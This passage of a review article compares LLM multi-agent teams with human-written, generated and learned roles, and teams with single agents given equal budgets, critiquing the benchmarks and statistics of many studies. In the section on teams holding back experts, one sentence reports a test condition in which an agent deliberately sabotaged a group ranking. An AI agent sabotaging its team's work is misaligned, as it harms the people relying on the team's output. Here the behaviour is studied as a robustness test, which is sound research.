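GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematical word problems, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. MetaGen did no better than G-Designer on MMLU and almost no better on GSM8K. On AQuA, it answered 17 more of the 254 questions correctly, a lead of nearly three standard errors, which is too large to dismiss. But the two systems differ in much more than their roles. For example, MetaGen can retry an answer that fails its checks.

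Fixing the roles in MetaGen while keeping its other components gives a more direct comparison. This lowered its score from 93.5% to 91.1% on MMLU and from 95.1% to 92.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Wang and colleagues call this the clearest loss from removing any component.

The MMLU result appears to be a difference of about four questions. Of the 15 MMLU scores in the main comparison, 13 match a whole number of correct answers out of 153, so the test set probably had 153 questions. Even if MetaGen gained those four questions and lost none, the exact test would give p = 0.125. The fixed-role version also scored below the ordinary fixed-role team in which every agent was connected (92.2%), so its roles may not have been very good. Wang and colleagues didn't run this comparison on AQuA or MNLI, where MetaGen had its largest leads.

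Another test compared MetaGen with a frozen version, whose roles and connections never changed, on a sequence of 50 MMLU questions, 50 MNLI questions and 50 programming problems. MetaGen got 91 of the 100 MMLU and MNLI questions right, and the frozen version got 86. The published results contain an error, because the overall scores don't match the averages of the three equal parts. MetaGen's scores of 94%, 88% and 100% average 94.0%, but the paper gives 92.7%. The frozen version's scores average 88.7%, but the paper gives 90.0%.

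MetaGen's low token use probably has little to do with its roles. It used 1.2 million tokens in a test where G-Designer used 8.2 million, but in the mixed sequence the frozen version used nearly as few tokens per question as MetaGen (2,673 against 2,483). A small team that stops early would explain most of the difference from G-Designer.

### Specialists that keep notes

In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026) tested ASPEC, a system that creates specialists during practice and lets them learn from experience. For GPQA, it practised on 89 questions with known answers.

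In ASPEC's first phase, a model called the Architect creates a specialist when a question needs one. Each specialist has an identity and a list of directives about how to think. The Architect can also merge specialists, and in one case it combined experts in quantum mechanics and astrophysics into a theoretical physicist. ASPEC then keeps up to five specialists, chosen for their scores and variety.

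In the second phase, the specialists work on practice questions and write notes on how they did. Each note records the type of problem, an approach, a likely mistake and a general rule. For example, the physicist's notes include a reminder to normalise a quantum wavefunction before calculating an average from it. When a new question arrives, the harness adds the most relevant notes to the specialist's prompt. A small trained network decides whether to keep the current team or call the Architect to assemble another.

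In one baseline, a model picks a role from a list people wrote, and a second call answers in that role. For GPQA, the list was physicist, chemist, biologist, scientific reasoning expert and graduate student. DyLAN is a team that people designed, while EvoAgent generates its specialists by repeatedly varying and selecting them. All the systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now dated.

| System | Who wrote the roles | MATH (400 questions) | MMLU (400) | GPQA (359) |
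|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, step by step | No roles | 74.5% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| One role from a list | People | 72.4% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| DyLAN | People | 75.4% | 88.9% | 61.3% |
| AutoAgents | A planner, with review | 73.4% | 85.3% | 56.8% |
| EvoAgent | A model | 75.9% | 88.3% | 61.5% |
| ASPEC | A model, with practice | 77.3% | 90.0% | 62.8% |

ASPEC beat the list by 5.4 points on GPQA, which is about 19 questions, or 1.5 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The two also differed in much more than the quality of the role, because ASPEC had several specialists, practice and notes, whereas the list was used to assign one job title to one agent.

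DyLAN and EvoAgent are a better comparison of human-designed and generated roles, because both are teams. EvoAgent scored 0.5 points higher than DyLAN on MATH, 0.6 lower on MMLU and 0.2 higher on GPQA, and each gap amounts to about two questions at most. Despite its role review, AutoAgents scored lower than the simple list on MMLU and GPQA and only one point higher on MATH.

Notes account for part of ASPEC's advantage. ASPEC scored 61.4% on GPQA without notes, level with DyLAN and EvoAgent, and 57.4% without any specialists. On these figures, notes contributed 1.4 of the 5.4 points that specialists added. The other four came from the specialists' prompts and the way ASPEC combined the specialists.

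This division isn't exact, because the finished physicist's own prompt also has a section headed "Learned from experience". Vu and colleagues don't make clear whether the version without memory lost that section. ASPEC may also have had help during the test. In the published procedure, the harness scores each answer and stores the result, and the Architect receives the last ten results when it redesigns the team. If those scores came from the answer key, ASPEC had information that the other systems lacked.

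The specialists' job titles probably don't explain the remaining gain. In five separate runs on GPQA, ASPEC settled on specialists in physics, chemistry and biology, all of which were already on the human-written list. Specialists trained on one subject also did about as well on another, for example when those trained on mathematics wrote programs. Their directives contain general advice, such as estimating the size of an answer before calculating it. That advice may have produced the gain instead, and people could put it into a fixed role.

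ASPEC used 3.2 million tokens on the GPQA test and 2.4 million for practice, fewer in total than the 7.1 million EvoAgent used on the test alone.

### Training the model along with its role

Two studies trained the underlying models to work in roles. *ExRole* groups the turns of earlier teams by what the agents did and how useful it was. It converts each group into a short instruction, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model under those instructions. The training gives credit for helpful turns as well as for the final answer.

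The gains were large on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. On MuSiQue, the trained team matched the reference answer exactly on 31.5% of questions, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles and 16.5% for a single agent. The team without roles was the strongest alternative, so hand-written roles did no better than having no roles. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained team reached 50.0%, 7.7 points above the best alternative.

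The wording of the roles can't explain these gains by itself. When the researchers swapped only the role prompts on 200 MuSiQue questions, the answers did not reliably improve. The alternatives used the same underlying model but not the same training objective, so better training may account for part or all of the lead.

The same problem affects *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025). In this study, three agents debated mathematics problems for two rounds. People wrote short role prompts about how to debate, such as "Please stick to your point of view for the debate", and each agent also had a learned list of numbers representing its role. Training rewarded responses close to the correct answer and encouraged the agents to behave differently from one another.

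The trained team beat an untrained debate in 44 of 49 combinations of model and dataset. For the six Llama models, the average gain ranged from 4.2 to 6.3 points. The Mistral model gained an average of 3.8 points over all seven datasets. The 18.3 points that Li and colleagues give for it is its gain on GSM8K alone.

Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what the roles added. With a small Llama 2 model, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points without the role prompts, by 3.3 points without the component that pushed agents to differ, and by 2.3 points without a component that coordinated the training and had no direct connection with roles. Each test supposedly used 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points at 70% accuracy. Some scores, such as 83.63%, are impossible with 100 questions, so it isn't clear how the researchers calculated them. None of the comparisons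 included experts chosen for the subject.

### Demographic personas and team leaders

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, varied agents by age, gender, ethnicity and white-collar or blue-collar job rather than by expertise. They tested four small models on question sets including CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA, where answers require several unstated steps.

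Personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points in teams of equals and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. In teams of equals, the loss was much clearer on CommonsenseQA than on StrategyQA. The paper marks every result in its breakdown by task as significant, including some with t values of only −1.16 and −0.25, which are normally too close to zero to be significant. The personas were unrelated to the questions, so the study provides little evidence about expert roles. The drop in accuracy fits the earlier finding that irrelevant details in a role can make a model less accurate.

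GPT-4o nevertheless rated conversations among equals higher for reasoning and teamwork when the agents had personas. Studies that measure quality only with a model judge, as Dochkina's did, can therefore favor discussions among varied characters even when those discussions produce more wrong answers.

The same experiment also tests coordinator-assigned roles, though less obviously. In teams with a leader, the leader read each question and told every agent what to concentrate on and how to reason. In teams of equals, every agent answered the whole question, then they discussed it and voted. Even without personas, the teams of equals scored about ten points higher on CommonsenseQA and six or nine points higher on StrategyQA, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

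But the leader's instructions were only one difference. The leader also made the final decision and could overrule the majority, so one agent's mistake could make the team's answer wrong. A model with seven or eight billion parameters may also be a poor leader. The result does show that a team with roles written for the question can do much worse if the rest of its procedure is worse.

### The comparisons side by side

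For each study, the table lists the comparison that comes closest to testing the effect of where the roles come from. Gains are in percentage points unless stated otherwise, and a negative number means the generated, chosen or learned roles did worse.

| Study or system | Who wrote the roles | Role review | Compared with | Gain | Equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappu and colleagues | A team member, during practice | Trials on practice questions | No fixed experts in the main comparisons | – | – |
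| Belov and colleagues | A model, for each question | None | Profiles written in advance | MMLU −1.4, BIG-bench −2.2, BIG-bench Hard −3.6 | No, about three times the tokens |
| MetaGen | Architect, for each question | Automatic checks, rewriting after failure | Same system with fixed roles | MMLU +2.4 | Not reported |
| ASPEC | Architect, during practice | Model judge picks among drafts | One role from a human-written list | MATH +4.9, MMLU +0.5, GPQA +5.4 | No |
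| EvoAgent | A model | Selection among variants | DyLAN, designed by people | MATH +0.5, MMLU −0.6, GPQA +0.2 | Not reported |
| AutoAgents | Planner, for each question | Observers | One role from a human-written list | MATH +1.0, MMLU −4.2, GPQA −0.6 | No |
| *ExRole* | Software, from earlier runs | None | Best alternative team or agent | MuSiQue +11.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA +7.7 | No, different training |
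| Li and colleagues | People, then training | None | Untrained debate | Seven mathematics sets, +3.8 to +6.3 on average | No, extra training |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Researchers (demographic personas) | None | Same teams without personas | −1.35 for equals, −0.3 with a leader | Same team size and rounds |
| Solo Performance Prompting | The answering model | None | Generic "Expert" | Ten-answer stories +2.9 | One call each |
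| Dochkina | Each agent | None | Fixed roles | +0.020 for Claude, −0.055 for GLM-5, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Same team size |
| *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* | People | Tryouts to match models to roles | Best of three random assignments | GPQA +3.6 and +6.0 | No |
| MorphAgent | Each agent | Automatic scores | Same agents without the scores | BigCodeBench +1.3 | Not clear |

The largest gains come from the systems that also trained the model, and the next largest from those that practised or tried several answers first. In the comparisons that come closest to changing only the roles, some differences are positive and others negative, and most are within three points of zero.

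Differences that small require much larger tests. Suppose self-assigned roles really add two points, and the two teams differ in whether they are right on one question in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, researchers would need about

2.8² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,000 questions,

roughly ten times as many as GPQA Diamond contains. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so there are enough available, but ASPEC's test used 400 of them and MetaGen's apparently used 153.

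## Role teams and a single agent with the same budget

Comparing one kind of role with another doesn't show whether a team was needed. Outperforming one short answer from a single agent is a weak test of a team, because the agent could use the same number of calls to reason for longer or to answer several times and take a vote.

### Counting the calls

Suppose A, B and C propose, review and revise their own roles before they work on the ice question.

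| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Each agent proposes a role | 3 |
| Each agent comments on the other two proposals | 3 |
| Each agent revises its role | 3 |
| Each agent does its part of the work | 3 |
| Total | 12 |

The roles take nine of the 12 calls. With AutoAgents' drafting loop, which can take 13 calls, the total could reach 16. Three agents with fixed roles need only three calls. A team can spread the overhead by reusing its roles, but it may still be large. ASPEC's practice came to about 6,700 tokens per question in its GPQA test.

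A single agent with 12 calls could use 11 of them to answer the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. In practice the errors overlap. By the formula for effective votes, an average correlation of 0.3 would make the 11 answers worth about 2.75 independent ones, and a majority of even three independent answers would be right only 78.4% of the time. The team therefore has to beat about 78% before anyone can credit its roles.

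### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela ran the most direct test of a role team against a single agent. The team's Solver, Fact Extractor, Skeptic and Second Solver worked in parallel, and an aggregator combined their outputs into one answer. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and required combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is current. The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set. The last column shows results for a setup in which several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer.

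| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Team with roles | Independent attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent was more accurate than the team at every budget except the smallest. The team was nearly as accurate at 10,000 tokens, but the budget was a cap, and the single agent usually stopped well below it. With Qwen on MuSiQue, the single agent used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens and answered 27.1% of questions correctly, while the team used 5,785 and answered 24.2% correctly. Across the two open-weight models, the team used about three to four times as many thinking tokens as the single agent at this cap.

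The team's win at 100 tokens is less impressive than it looks, because more than four-fifths of the lead came from the Gemini models, and Google treats their thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. With a nominal budget of 100 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 124 words of visible reasoning as a single agent and 582 as a team. The same problem affects the team's other notable wins, which were with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10,000 tokens, by 71.8% to 69.2% on FRAMES and 44.7% to 42.8% on MuSiQue.

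Tran and Kiela also compared a single agent, question by question, with a different team, in which a planner divided each question into steps for a chain of agents. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a team. For Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. In 23 of Gemini's 124 cases, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning but did not submit it.

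They offer a general reason why teams lose information in this way. Let C be everything the single agent can read, M the messages that agents pass on, and Y the correct answer. Since the agents derive M from C, information theory gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. An ideal reader of C could therefore do at least as well as any reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, however, and the inequality does not cover a team in which some agent knows something outside C.

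To simulate a model that reads less well, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen's reasoning text before it gave its answer. When they masked 70% of the text or replaced 70% of it with random tokens, the chain of agents overtook the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to ordinary use.

Other controlled comparisons mostly agree. *Do More Agents Help?* covers six team systems with fixed or evolving workflows, on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. At most one of the six beat a single agent with the same tools. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) reports on 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. In what appears to be an earlier version of this work, Kim and colleagues found that teams helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks.

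*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) also describes a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which repeated sampling with a vote beat six automated team systems in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot to read, having human experts divide the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The automated systems failed on that task too, which is a bad sign for letting teams design their own roles.

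A single agent may get some of the benefit of several roles in one pass. Zeng and colleagues blended roles by combining the changes each role makes to a model's internal activations. They report results competitive with teams at a twentieth of the cost.

### When a team holds back its best member

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams of different models could match their strongest member. This study is separate from the one in which a team revised its own roles during practice. Four models without assigned roles each answered a question, then discussed it together for four rounds and voted. If every model spoke once a round, that took at least 20 calls per question. Each benchmark had 100 questions.

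| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
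| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports a loss of up to 41.1%, which comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. It is the gap between 28.0% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, as a share of 47.5%. For teams that knew who the expert was, the largest gap was 24%, although the abstract says their loss also reached 41.1%.

The last column also sets a very high standard, because the "expert" is whichever model happened to be right on each question. If four agents guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 68% of the time. The team trailed the best single model by two points or less on four benchmarks and by 10.5 on MATH-500. Someone who didn't know which model was best might reasonably prefer the team, since it also beat the vote without discussion every time. But it did not beat the best model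 on any benchmark, despite using many more calls.

The clearest evidence that teams waste expertise comes from the teams that received a hint. The researchers used the answer key to tell each team which member had the most expertise on the question. On Humanity's Last Exam, these teams scored 36.0%, but they would have scored 47.5% by copying that member's answers.

Pappu and colleagues studied the reason with ranking tasks, such as ordering 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One agent received the official ranking and the explanation for it. In one discussion, this agent explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise.

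If one expert has the right position and the other agents all place an item d positions too high, the average of N agents is wrong by

d × (N − 1) / N.

That is half of d in a team of two, three-quarters in a team of four and seven-eighths in a team of eight. The real teams negotiated instead of calculating averages, but they also did worse relative to the expert as they grew from two to eight agents. Teams that compromised more had larger losses, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 on two of the three ranking tasks. Compromising also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

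Agents can't usefully average the answers to a factual question, but they can outvote the member who is right or persuade it to change its answer. If only A notices the salt water, calling A the expert may not prevent this. Giving A the right to submit the team's answer would prevent it, provided the team knew in advance to trust A.

### Long tasks and fresh contexts

A team has a better case when one agent would have to read too much. Anchan and Sen model an agent that becomes less reliable as its context fills. They measure the cost of a step as −log(chance of success), so that the costs of successive steps add up. In their invented example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and each step costs

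0.002 + 0.000005 × tokens in context.

The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A new agent starts with the description and a 300-token summary, and each handover adds a penalty of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of losing something important. These figures give the following chances of finishing without a mistake.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every five transactions |
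|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 40.8% |

With the same figures, one agent has a 96.8% chance of completing a three-step task, while three agents with one step each have a 93.2% chance. The ice question is that short, so handovers would probably do more harm than good.

Anchan and Sen then measured both costs on a real ledger task with one model and used the results to predict that starting a new agent every five steps would do better on tasks longer than ten steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine points of their predictions. They didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted ten-step threshold is unconfirmed.

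Each agent in this experiment took over the same job from the one before, rather than specialising. A single agent can get a similar benefit by summarising its finished work and clearing the rest from its context.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the same trade-off with the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress a message while keeping its useful content. The gain at each handover is

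gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ(m).

M is everything in the first agent's context, and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is the amount of information the message leaves out, and Δ(m) is the part of it that the next agent needed. β is larger for stronger models, which make better use of long contexts and so lose more when a message omits something. Leaving out A's and B's working does no harm if C needs only the two volumes, but it does if C also has to check the density.

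The formula is more useful for organising the argument than for predicting a result. It counts all omitted text as a benefit, even text that would have done no harm. Yu and colleagues also used the nature of each task to judge how much a message would have to contain, and did not measure β.

Their experiments are still informative because they kept the roles fixed. Two systems followed the same sequence of subtasks with the same role assignments and the same limit on total steps. One was a single agent that kept the full history. The other was a team of separate agents that saw only their own subtask and a short message. The table shows the team's lead over the single agent in percentage points.

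| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

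The team did better on the first three tasks, which need only short messages between agents, though its lead was much smaller with the strongest model. On the other tasks, the strongest model always did better as a single agent with the full history. The biggest reversal was on TravelPlanner's hard constraints, which the whole itinerary has to satisfy.

On ALFWorld, a single agent with no imposed subtasks scored 36.6%, 50.7% and 90.3% with the three models, compared with 54.5%, 55.2% and 89.5% for the team. The team had no advantage with the strongest model. Giving the single agent the team's subtask instructions lowered its score with every model, by 19.4 points with the strongest. For that model, dividing the task lowered the score, and giving each agent a separate context only made up for the loss.

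### Different tools, models and information

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result for a team with roles tied to specific tools. An orchestrator planned the work and could delegate it to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. All four ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The table compares this team with single agents that had the same tools, with extended reasoning switched on for the orchestrator and the single agents.

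| Benchmark | One 8B agent | 8B team | One 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

These scores don't support the claim in the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The team beat the 32B agent only on AIME, tied on GAIA, and lost on the other three benchmarks. The AIME scores fit a test of 60 problems, so the team's lead there is six problems.

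The comparison with one 8B agent is more favourable, because the team scored higher on every benchmark and used about 43% fewer tokens. But roles were not the only difference, since Żywot and colleagues gave only the orchestrator a compact record of earlier results, while the single agent reread its whole history before each step. The specialists' ability mattered little. On GAIA, the 8B orchestrator scored 23.0% with 1.7B specialists and 23.6% with 32B specialists.

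Using different underlying models can help if each gets a role that suits it. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), the best team on a set of tool-use tasks had GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor. It scored 83.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best pair. Teams with the same three roles but one model throughout scored only 68% to 73%, about the same as one agent working alone, so the roles alone made little difference. The researchers found the best combination of models by trying several, and a team that chooses its own roles would need some other way to learn its members' strengths.

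Extra agents can also gather information. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild programs that they could run but not read. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The extra agents helped most when they investigated how the program behaved before the lead agent wrote any code. A strong lead with cheap investigators achieved 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of its added cost. Samway and colleagues did not give the single agent the same budget as the teams, so it might have done as well with the same money.

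Some information may also be private, for example because only one agent has permission to read a file. Pappu and colleagues tested a version of this with an election task in which each agent knew different facts about the candidates. Teams' errors exceeded the expert baseline by 66% when nobody knew who held which facts, and by 17% when the agents knew. The second figure is uncertain (a standard error of almost 18 points), but it suggests that agents could use role descriptions to decide whom to ask. If no rule requires the information to be kept separate, though, a developer can give all of it to one agent.

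An outside evaluator also adds information, such as whether a program passes its tests. Anchan and Sen cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that, without new signals from outside, no team can beat an ideal single decision-maker with the same information. A single agent can also consult the evaluator, so a fair comparison has to let both systems submit work to it the same number of times. Otherwise the difference could distort the result, as it did between the teams that Yang and colleagues tested.
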